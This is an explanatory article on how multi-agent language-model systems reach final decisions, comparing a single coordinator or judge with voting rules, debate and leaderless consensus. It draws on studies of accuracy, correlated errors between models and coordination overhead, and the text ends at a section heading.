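# When one agent or one person decides for a multi-agent language model system: how it fails

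## Who makes the final decision in a multi-agent system

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a plan. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and memory, picks an action such as a web search, receives the result, and repeats until it returns an answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations from the Gradient Institute, uses "agent" only for systems that choose their own next step. It calls a fixed script that uses a language model at each stage a "workflow", because the programmer has set the order in advance.

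A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that work on one task and exchange messages or share files. These systems are attractive because they divide labour. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* that specialised agents can handle subtasks at the same time, and that no single agent has to hold all the knowledge the task needs.

Suppose a housing association wants a report on whether heat pumps keep old houses warm through a cold winter. One agent, the coordinator (also called the orchestrator, lead agent or manager), splits the request into parts, assigns them to four other agents, called workers, and combines the results. One worker searches for field studies, another summarises them, a third writes code to re-analyse the energy data, and a fourth compares the draft with its sources. Reid and colleagues describe research pipelines much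 like this one as a typical use of multi-agent systems.

Most choices in a multi-agent system are local. For example, a search agent can pick its own search terms without telling the other agents. System-level decisions are choices that bind the whole team. For a team writing a report for a housing association, these include which of two contradictory field studies to base the conclusion on, whether to search for another hour or stop, and whether to send the draft to the association or back for revision. An agent or person who can settle such a decision alone has the final say, whether or not they hear from the others first. If the agents vote, no single agent or person has the final say.

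### Three jobs that often sit with one agent

The coordinator in the heat-pump team divides the work, checks the results and makes the final decision. Builders often give all three jobs to the same agent. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, describes the usual arrangement, in which a central orchestrator breaks the request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialised workers, monitors their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

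Different agents or people can do these jobs, though. The coordinator could plan the report, the fifth agent could check it, and a human editor could decide whether to publish it. In debate systems, where several agents argue over the same question, a judge may pick the answer without having divided any work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats authority, aggregation (how the system combines partial results) and termination (when it stops) as separate settings for the designer to configure.

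Dividing the work, checking it and making the final decision go wrong in different ways. If the coordinator never assigns the question of running costs, the report will omit it, however carefully the existing chapters are checked. If the checking is lax, an invented citation gets through. A bad final decision can waste good work, as when the team finds the better field study and summarises it correctly, but the coordinator goes with the other one. Bad division is probably the hardest of these failures for the workers to catch because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they generally cannot see the full task.

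### How often one agent decides

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, made an early count. They sorted 52 multi-agent frameworks by the way each group arrives at a decision, and decision by a single agent came out as the most common method. A tally of their full list gives these numbers:

| How the system decides | Frameworks | What the group contains |
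|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 23 | 22 with a pre-assigned deciding role, 1 with a small ruling group |
| No collective decision, or none specified | 15 | 5 linear workflows, 5 simulations, 3 decentralised teams, 2 systems that rely on human judgement |
| Plurality vote | 13 | 5 that seek consensus, 4 that take the option with the most votes, 3 games whose rules require a vote, 1 simulated court |
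| Externally set utilities | 1 | Agents that act as digital proxies for people |

Zhao and colleagues call the first group "dictatorial", a term from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences turn into collective decisions. A rule is dictatorial if one agent's approval alone makes a decision final, even if that agent listens to every other agent first. Their plurality group is broader than its name, since it also includes majority voting and unanimous consensus. In the utilitarian group, which has one member, someone other than the agents sets a numerical value for each possible outcome, and the system picks the outcome with the highest total.

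The agent that makes the final decision may be called a leader, decider, commander, judge, critic, evaluator, inspector, planner, teacher or recruiter. Some of these names describe work other than deciding, such as dividing up tasks (planner) or checking results (critic, inspector). Designers often seem to have given the final decision to whichever agent did the job they already considered central, without treating it as a separate choice. Zhao and colleagues similarly complain that research on these systems had concentrated on how agents communicate and neglected how they decide.

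The count of 23 depends on who classifies the systems. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey with its own table of systems, classifies two of the 23 as decentralised: the debate system MAD and the role-playing system CAMEL. MAD could be called decentralised because its debaters argue as equals, or centralised because a judge then produces the answer. Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, cite MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, as an example of centralised decision-making, whereas Zhao and colleagues classify it as a linear workflow with no collective decision. Moving these three systems would leave the one-agent group at 22, still well ahead of voting.

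The survey's age is a bigger limitation. Forty of the 52 works in Zhao and colleagues' list are dated 2023 and the rest 2024, so the survey covers what researchers were prototyping in roughly the first two years of the field. It doesn't show which systems companies run now.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger and more recent count, but only for debate systems. It covers 151 distinct designs from 141 studies, found in searches that ended in July 2025. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of these designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% are hybrids, in which the agents usually try to agree first and a judge decides after a tie or a set number of rounds. The remaining 4.6% use other arrangements, such as leaving the final decision to the user.

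The difference between the two counts doesn't show that single deciders became less common, because Motger and colleagues excluded systems in which agents carry out distinct subtasks and simply pass the results along, as most teams built like the heat-pump one do. In their review, collective decisions prevail in mathematics and logic, where an answer is right or wrong and votes are easy to count, while judges are typical in tasks that require weighing qualities against each other, such as medical diagnosis or the evaluation of texts. A report on heat pumps is closer to the second kind of task, because the workers can't turn five chapters into one argument by voting. In some designs, the judge sees only a summary written by another agent instead of the full record.

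Outside debate, the evidence on current practice is less precise. *InconLens* calls centralised systems one of the most widely used architectures in practice, but gives no count. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of medical agent systems, found a full multi-agent design in about 82% of the systems it assessed, while about 57% had only partial central orchestration. Many had some layer of coordination but no controller that tracks the state of the whole system, enforces policy and keeps an auditable sequence of steps.

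### Systems that leave the decision to a person

Two of the 15 frameworks without a collective decision rule are scientific tools that, according to Zhao and colleagues, involve human judgement in system-level decisions. Both come from Markus Buehler's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023) applies a team of agents to mechanics problems that require retrieving theory, writing and running code, and analysing the results. *ProtAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) combines language models with physics and machine learning to design proteins that do not occur in nature.

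*LLM Agents for Education* (2025) lists the five members of the ProtAgents team as User, Planner, Assistant, Critic and Group Chat Manager. The User is presumably a person. Zhao and colleagues classify the system's decision-making only as "human judgement", which does not establish what that person decides. The phrase could cover at least three different powers: choosing the question, approving the plan before the agents work on it, and accepting or rejecting the finished design. Choosing the question is a weak form of control that the user of almost any software has. Approving the plan is stronger, though the agents may still carry it out badly. Only the power to accept or reject the design gives the person the final say over what the system delivers, and even then the person has to be able to tell a good protein from a bad one, which may take a simulation or a laboratory test.

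A human approver is a person whose consent the system needs before it acts or delivers a result. Many claims that a human is "in the loop" leave unclear whether the person must approve the answer or only asked the question. The difference matters for accountability, because someone who only asked the question has not approved the answer.

### Why designers put one decider at the centre

The most common argument for a single decision-maker is efficiency. Zhao and colleagues, who criticize the method, grant that it is often computationally efficient. Part of the saving is in communication. A team of *n* agents needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels if every agent can talk to every other, but only *n* − 1 if all messages go through a coordinator. For the five agents in the heat-pump team, that is ten channels against four, and for a team of twenty it is 190 against 19. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin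 Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, describes central planning as a way to avoid the defects of all-to-all dialogue and also remove conflicts, since a single planner generates every robot's actions.

Agreement among equals can also be slow. Cho and colleagues had three agents trade goods for ten rounds under six different voting rules. When the rule required unanimity, the agents kept the previous allocation in 93% of rounds and ended with a total benefit 39% lower than under the best-performing rule. This is stronger evidence against unanimity than for a coordinator, because agents using a majority vote reached about 80% of the possible maximum by the third round, and the experiment included no centralised team for comparison.

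A coordinator also sees what every worker has delivered, so it can notice that two chapters of the heat-pump report rely on the same study, or that nobody has covered running costs. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that assigns a separate agent to each document. It justifies its coordinator by citing Google's controlled comparison of systems with and without one, which found that errors multiply less under central coordination than among independent agents.

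The coordinator's position also makes a system easier to debug. According to *InconLens*, the coordinator's messages compactly summarize the system's intermediate states, assessments of progress and changes of strategy. An engineer who wants to know why the heat-pump report relied on the weaker study can start with those messages instead of reading every exchange between agents. This only helps if the coordinator recorded the relevant step, and if it misunderstood a worker's result, its messages will contain the same mistake.

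The last reason is that someone should answer for the result. Central control makes it easier to locate a decision, and the auditable sequence of steps that a full controller should produce under the healthcare taxonomy would help an investigator reconstruct it. But a language model cannot be held accountable, since nobody can sue it or dismiss it. A person or an organisation has to take responsibility for the output, which is one reason to put a human approver at the end of the process. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that manual human evaluation is the most common way teams evaluate their agents, and that it is somewhat more common for deployed agents than in the wider sample, which includes prototypes and research systems. But a team that relies heavily on people to evaluate its agents may still have them approve very few individual results.

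Concentrating decisions in one place creates risks as well as these advantages. According to Cho and colleagues, the known weaknesses of centralised designs are biased decisions and a single point of failure, which is a component whose failure makes the whole system fail. The paper on robot teams adds that coordination depends entirely on how capable the central model is. Tran and colleagues write that a system with decentralised control can keep running when some of its components fail. However, Reid and colleagues warn that agents which collaborate as equals are highly susceptible to groupthink and can reinforce each other's invented facts, so a team without a coordinator may agree on the wrong field study just as firmly as a coordinator would have chosen it.

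Whether a central decider is a good idea therefore depends on the particular agent or person and on the load it has to carry. Three questions help to assess any given case:

- **Does the centre judge well?** It has to recognise the better of two studies when the workers disagree, and to notice when a confident summary is wrong.
- **Can it keep up?** The nineteen channels in a team of twenty all lead to the same agent, and a human approver reads far more slowly than agents write.
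- **Can it answer for the outcome?** When the housing association asks why the report recommended what it did, someone must be able to reconstruct the decision, and someone must have had enough real control over it to take responsibility.

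## An experiment that compares one decider with a vote

Zhao and colleagues also tested how the decision method affects accuracy. They gave multiple-choice questions to groups of ten agents and changed only the rule that turned ten opinions into one answer. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. Each agent ranked the options from best to worst, and an answer counted as correct if the right option came first in the group's final ranking.

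The questions came from three standard tests of language models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, such as accounting and medicine, with four options per question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Eight models took each test, which makes 24 pairings of model and test. Every accuracy is an average over five runs.

### Blind, informed and misinformed deciders

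A blind decider is one of the ten agents, picked at random. The system adopts its ranking without showing it the other nine agents' rankings. Because the pick is random, a blind decider is as accurate as the average single agent, so it is the baseline for the other methods.

An informed decider is an eleventh agent running on the same model. It reads the question and the ten rankings, then produces its own ranking, and it may overrule all ten. This setup most closely matches a coordinator that reads its workers' results before deciding.

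A misinformed decider does the same job, but the ten rankings it receives are random. If it relies on its own judgement, it should do about as well as the blind decider. Any drop below that level measures how much good judgement it gives up because of bad advice.

### One set of ballots, three winners

In a vote, the agents submit their rankings and a short program applies a fixed rule to them, but different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Suppose seven agents rank four options, A to D:

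| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | B | D | C | A |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. A has three, B and C have two each, and D has none, so A wins.

Borda count scores each option by its place on every ballot. With four options, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. B gets 14 points, C 12, A 9 and D 7. B wins because no agent ranks it last, although only two agents rank it first.

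Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. All seven agents prefer B to D. The agents also prefer C to A, C to B, C to D, B to A and D to A, each by four to three. The rule locks in the most lopsided results first and skips any later result that would contradict them. No results conflict here, so the final order is C, B, D, A, and C wins.

A blind decider would return A with probability 3/7, and B and C with probability 2/7 each. No formula predicts the choice of the informed decider, which could read these ballots and still choose D.

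Social choice theory judges these rules by criteria. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to choose any option that beats every other option head to head. C does so here but loses under plurality and Borda, so both rules violate the criterion. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two options not depend on a third. Plurality violates this too. If C drops out, four agents have B as their first choice and B defeats A, though no agent has changed how it ranks A against B. The majority criterion requires a rule to choose any option that more than half the voters rank first. Borda count can violate it, and so can a blind decider who belongs to the minority. Ranked pairs meets the majority and Condorcet criteria but not independence.

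The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule has this kind of problem. With three or more options, the only way to combine rankings that always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence is to adopt one voter's ranking, which is called a dictatorship. A single decider therefore meets all three conditions and no vote does, but this helps little if the decider doesn't know the answer.

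### How accurate each method was

These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the 24 pairings:

| Model and test | Blind | Informed | Misinformed | Plurality | Borda | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.1 | 70.9 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.8 | 64.7 | 36.9 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen-2-72B, ARC-Challenge | 85.8 | 86.0 | 36.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

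With GPT-4, consulting the other agents raised the single decider's accuracy by 6.5 points, almost as much as a plurality vote did. But the informed decider needs the same ten ballots as the vote, plus one more call to the model, so the argument that a single decider is more efficient doesn't apply when it consults every agent on the same question.

In the 24 pairings, the informed decider beat the blind one in 13, tied in two and lost in nine. The informed decider beat plurality in six, four of them on MMLU-Pro, by at most 1.8 points. Plurality beat the blind decider more consistently, in 22 pairings, but its gains were mostly small. In half the pairings, ten voters were at most 0.6 points better than one.

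The most striking result came from the misinformed decider, which received ten random rankings. A Qwen agent in this role answered 36.7% of the science questions correctly, but would have answered about 86% correctly if it had ignored the ballots. The rankings contradicted one another, which could have warned the agent that something was wrong, yet it still gave up answers it could have found alone. On the same test, GPT-4 lost only 5.2 points against its blind baseline, whereas GPT-3.5 lost 47. A coordinator with this weakness would be a poor safeguard against workers that return nonsense.

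The ranking format probably made the GPT-4 baseline look worse than the model was, which would overstate the gain from voting. When GPT-4 agents scored the options instead of ranking them, the group reached 80.7% on MMLU, and the number of agents made little difference. A single GPT-4 agent could therefore get most of the benefit of the ten-agent vote by scoring the options.

The format caused trouble for small models as well. A vote needed ten complete, correctly formatted rankings, and Llama-3-8B supplied them for only 1,946 of the 5,700 MMLU questions. The paper counts 4,961 valid results for the same model's informed decider, so the two accuracies may cover different questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had valid rankings for nearly all of MMLU, and the Qwen model for all of ARC-Challenge, so this problem hardly touches the table above. (The results call that model Qwen-2-72B, while the appendix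 lists Qwen1.5-72B.)

The experiment also differs from a working agent team. Its GPT models are snapshots from November 2023 and January 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Every question had fixed options and a known right answer, while the agents writing the heat-pump report have to compose their own conclusion, with no known right answer to check it against. Each group ran on one model, so the experiment couldn't show whether voting helps more when the voters run on different models.

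### When some of the agents are unreliable

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the working agents one at a time with agents that returned random rankings. Under most voting rules, accuracy held up until about four of the ten agents were unreliable, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy collapsed earliest with the informed decider. According to the paper, this is because the whole system fails once the decider can no longer judge.

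Plurality held up particularly well because four random ballots add about one vote to each of four options, while the six working agents mostly name the same option. However, random failure is a mild test. If the four faulty agents all named the same wrong option, they would win whenever the other six split three to three.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It put faulty agents into three kinds of team. Accuracy fell least, by 5.5%, in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees the others. It fell by 10.5% in teams of equals and by 23.7% in teams where each agent hands its work to the next. The paper attributes the hierarchical teams' smaller drop to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same answer and can discard a bad one.

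The two results are consistent because a different agent fails in each. A central agent can catch a worker's error if other workers have done the same subtask, but there is no similar protection against its own errors. In the heat-pump team, each worker does a different job, so the coordinator would have no second version to compare and would also lose much of the protection against workers' errors.

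### The arithmetic of independent voters

The mathematical case for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and voters who judge independently, each with the same probability *p* of being right. For an odd number of voters *M*, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses a vote to classify speakers in council meetings, gives the chance of a correct majority as the sum of

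C(*M*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *k*)

over every *k* that makes a majority. C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right.

Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time:

- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0%.
- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

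If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, nearly 14 points better than one voter. Eleven such voters would reach 92.2%. But voting lowers accuracy when the voters are weak. If each of five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

A single GPT-4 agent was right 75.6% of the time. Nine independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 95.6% of the time, but the actual group of ten agents reached only 82.5%.

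### What shared errors do to the gain

The shortfall probably occurs because the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one question in five, all five voters share a misconception and answer wrongly. On the remaining questions they judge independently, and each is right 87.5% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 78.7% of the time. Adding voters barely helps, because no group can exceed 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority of a very large group is wrong exactly when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

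Another measure of the loss is the group's effective number of independent voters. If *n* voters have an average correlation *r* between their errors, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). *Odds Law* notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Agents that share one model are much more alike than that. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four approve-or-reject tasks, such as checking code or verifying facts. When they ran the same model several times, the median correlation between the runs was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than one run. This largely explains why ten copies of one model often gained little from voting in the earlier experiment.

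Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Li and Hai found correlations of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. Their measure describes hidden tendencies behind the votes, so it doesn't fit the simple formula above. Under their own statistical model, if voters are each right 70% of the time and correlate at 0.6, an infinitely large committee would be right about 75% of the time, while five independent voters with the same accuracy would do much better.

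*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if they had judged independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a judge counted as wrong may only have disagreed with most annotators. But even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

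A vote can also do worse than its best member. In Kohli's second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best single judge scored 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These results seem to favour a single decider, provided that the designer knows which model to appoint. Kohli identified the best judge by checking against the human labels, which a working system wouldn't have. The best judge also changed from Qwen3-32B on the first dataset to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A designer who chose a decider based on one test could easily have the wrong one for the next.

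Shared errors weaken a central judge as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated weaker models, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models better than itself. A coordinator built on the same model as its workers is therefore likely to approve the errors it shares with them.

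One way to improve a group's decisions is to give its members different information. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, one model classified each speaker three times, with different examples and context each time. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classification, because the errors differed. Workers in an agent team often see different material, so they may be less alike than ten copies answering the same question.

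The second is to examine the reasoning instead of counting answers. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote did not select it when most of the others were wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for checking whether the reasoning behind each answer is valid. A good central decider is supposed to do this, but the informed deciders in the 2024 experiment saw only rankings, so they had no reasoning to check.

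A simpler adjustment is to change the number of votes needed. If a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection, requiring four approvals out of five may be better than requiring three. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error, and allowing for errors that voters share, cut Li and Hai's measure of loss by 15.7% compared with a plain majority. Most of that reduction came from weighing the harms rather than from correcting for shared errors.

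### Whether the agents should talk first

Agents that debate before voting can correct one another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much this adds. Five agents on the same small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. In one condition they voted immediately, and in the others they first read each other's answers and revised their own for two to five rounds.

Voting without debate had the highest accuracy on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, two rounds of debate among equals 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. After five rounds of debate, accuracy had fallen to 70.5%. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with a plain vote than with any form of debate.

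Choi and colleagues also tried a centralised debate, in which one agent combined the others' answers and wrote the updated answer in each round. With both models, this did worse on average than a single agent. The drop was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen's centralised debate got 43% to 55% right and a vote got 99%. But on medical questions and two tests of everyday reasoning, centralised debate beat the vote by up to 2.7 points. A central agent can spoil correct answers when it rewrites everyone's arithmetic, but it seems to do better on questions of knowledge.

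Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a mathematical model in which each agent shifts towards the answers it sees, in proportion to how many agents gave them. The model assumes that agents who are right persuade others no more effectively than agents who are wrong, so on average, belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. If agents can recognise a better argument, this assumption fails and debate should help. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence than misleading ones.

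Voting rules matter more in tasks without fixed options. In the trading experiment by Cho and colleagues, groups that ranked the proposed allocations averaged 77% of the maximum benefit over the first three rounds, compared with 64% for groups that needed a majority. By the tenth round the two were almost equal, so the rule affected how quickly groups reached a good result more than the final result itself. Long discussion added little because messages grew 84% longer while their similarity to the previous round's messages reached 90%.

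### Agreement without a leader

In the experiments so far, a program counted the votes. Agents that have to reach agreement by themselves can fail at even a trivial decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to sixteen agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number won, and none of them was faulty. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

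In most failed runs, the agents stalled rather than agreeing on an invalid number. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when they warned that some might be present. Adding agents that actually tried to prevent agreement lowered the success rate further. Both models were small and came from one family, so stronger models may do better. Still, a coordinator could have settled this task in one step by naming a number, which is probably the clearest advantage of a single decider in any of these experiments.

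Computer scientists worked out decades ago how many faulty members a group can tolerate. In the classical problem, a faulty agent may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that a procedure can guarantee agreement only if the group has at least 3*B* + 1 members, where *B* is the number of faulty ones, so ten agents can tolerate three. But the guarantee depends on the non-faulty agents following the procedure, and agents that are merely told to agree don't reliably follow it. The same paper found that language model agents can fail to agree even when the number of faulty members is well below the limit.

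Some fault-tolerant systems rely on a leader that proposes an answer for the other agents to approve. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, identify two weaknesses. Several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays, because each rejected proposal means another round. The other agents may also approve a mediocre answer because it is better than their own. In the paper's example, the fourth-best of seven answers wins a majority with the votes of the agents whose answers were no better.

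In their alternative, which has no leader, worker agents answer in parallel and a separate group of evaluators scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, so a few extreme scores can't move the result far. The system doesn't ask agents how confident they are. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) warns that methods that ask for confidence assume a faulty agent will report it honestly.

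Jo and Park's design requires an honest majority of evaluators, but honest evaluators' judgements may not be independent. If most of them share a misconception about heat pumps, the geometric median will treat the one dissenting evaluator as the outlier.

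## Google's controlled comparison of systems with and without a coordinator

The tests of voting and debate mostly used questions that an agent can answer without doing anything in the outside world. Many coordinators direct a different kind of work, in which agents search the web, edit files and react to what they find. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with and without a coordinator on this kind of task. Most of the team worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind. (Yubin Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who studied correlated errors.)

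The first version appeared in December 2025 and covered 180 combinations of model, team design and test. A revision added two tests, which raised the total to 260 and weakened several of the original conclusions.

### Five ways to organise the agents

In the simplest design, a single agent works through the whole task and remembers everything it has seen. The other four designs are teams, usually with three workers:

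- In the independent design, the workers never exchange messages, and the system joins their outputs end to end. Nobody compares the outputs or takes a vote.
- In the centralised design, a coordinator directs the workers for up to five rounds. Workers can talk only to the coordinator.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate as equals for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus.
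- The hybrid design has a coordinator but also allows some messages between workers.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.7 to 4.5. They gave all the agents the same tools and task instructions. They also tried to give every design the same amount of computing, so that the benefit of thinking longer wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of coordination. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per task for every design.

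The systems were less closely matched than this suggests. The paper's appendix limits the single agent to ten steps per task. The centralised team's three workers could each take three steps in each of five rounds, 45 in all, and the debating team could take 27. The paper also describes the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. If the single agent ran out of steps on some tasks, part of any team's advantage came from extra work.

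### Where a coordinator helped and where it hurt

The last two columns of this table give each team's change in success rate relative to the single agent:

| Test | Task | One agent's success rate | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over several web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
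| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 34.4% | −19% | −6% |
| PlanCraft | Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. In finance, the coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 points. The rows for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are averages of the paper's results for individual models. (The text of the paper counts eight models on these two tests, but its table lists nine, and averaging all nine reproduces the published −19%.)

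The coordinator's team clearly beat a single agent on only one of the six tests. Agents that debated as equals did better than the coordinator's team on four. Even in finance, the team led the debaters by only 63.1% to 60.9%, or about one question per model on a 50-question test.

The software and terminal results are the least certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks. The margin of error for one model with one design is typically about 20 percentage points either way, and individual models' scores moved in opposite directions when a coordinator was added. On the terminal tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to 10%, while GPT-5 rose from 30% to 45%.

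Finance tasks suit a team because they divide naturally into parts. In the execution records that Kim and colleagues examined, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, then spent several more turns exploring without covering the subject adequately. The coordinator gave these lines of research to different workers, who pursued them at the same time.

But the independent team, whose members never communicated, also improved on the single agent by 57% in finance. About 70% of the coordinator's gain therefore seems to have come from several agents searching in parallel. The coordinator added roughly eight points, from about 55% to 63%, by directing the search and combining the findings.

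### A three-step job with too many workers

PlanCraft is the opposite case. One of its tasks is to make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent did this in three turns. It looked up the recipe (six diorite blocks in a two-by-three pattern), placed the blocks on the crafting grid, and crafted the wall.

The coordinator divided the same job among three workers. It told the first to research the recipe, which takes one instant lookup, and the second to check which materials were available, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker, which crafted the wall, had a necessary job. The workers then had to report back, and the coordinator had to read the reports, so the team spent much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

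*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a simple formula for this overhead. If a job has *k* steps that must happen in order, one agent uses tokens only for those steps. A team also uses tokens for each handoff between agents, both to send a summary and to work out what the summary omitted. With three steps of 100 tokens each and two handoffs that each take 25 tokens to send and 20 to reconstruct, one agent needs 300 tokens and the team needs 390. The extra 90 are wasted unless one of the workers can see or do something that the others can't.

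Problems with handoffs can't be the whole explanation, though. The independent team's workers sent each other no messages, yet the team did worst of all on PlanCraft, with a success rate 70% below the single agent's. Dividing a sequential job seems to hurt performance even without coordination, perhaps because no worker carries the plan through from beginning to end.

The coordinator caused this failure by delegating jobs that one worker should have done alone, not by making the final decision.

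### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The paper gives these averages for the five designs:

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification in execution records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
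| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The team with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks. It also had slightly more overhead than the debating team, so these results don't support using a coordinator to reduce overhead. However, workers can act simultaneously, so a team that takes more turns may still finish first.

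When the total token budget is fixed, extra turns leave fewer tokens for each turn. With 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent can use about 670 per turn, but a team with a coordinator can use only about 170, so each agent can do less reasoning before it must report or respond.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve for *n* agents is 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little capacity to reason well.

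That limit may come from the designs they tested rather than from team size. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the diminishing returns to agents having to read an unlimited amount of other agents' output. In the design it proposes, agents post findings to a shared datastore and nobody assigns jobs. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. An agent that failed at every step posted nothing, and the others could continue without it. If the coordinator of a centralised team fails, nobody is left to assign the next job.

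### When a single agent is already good enough

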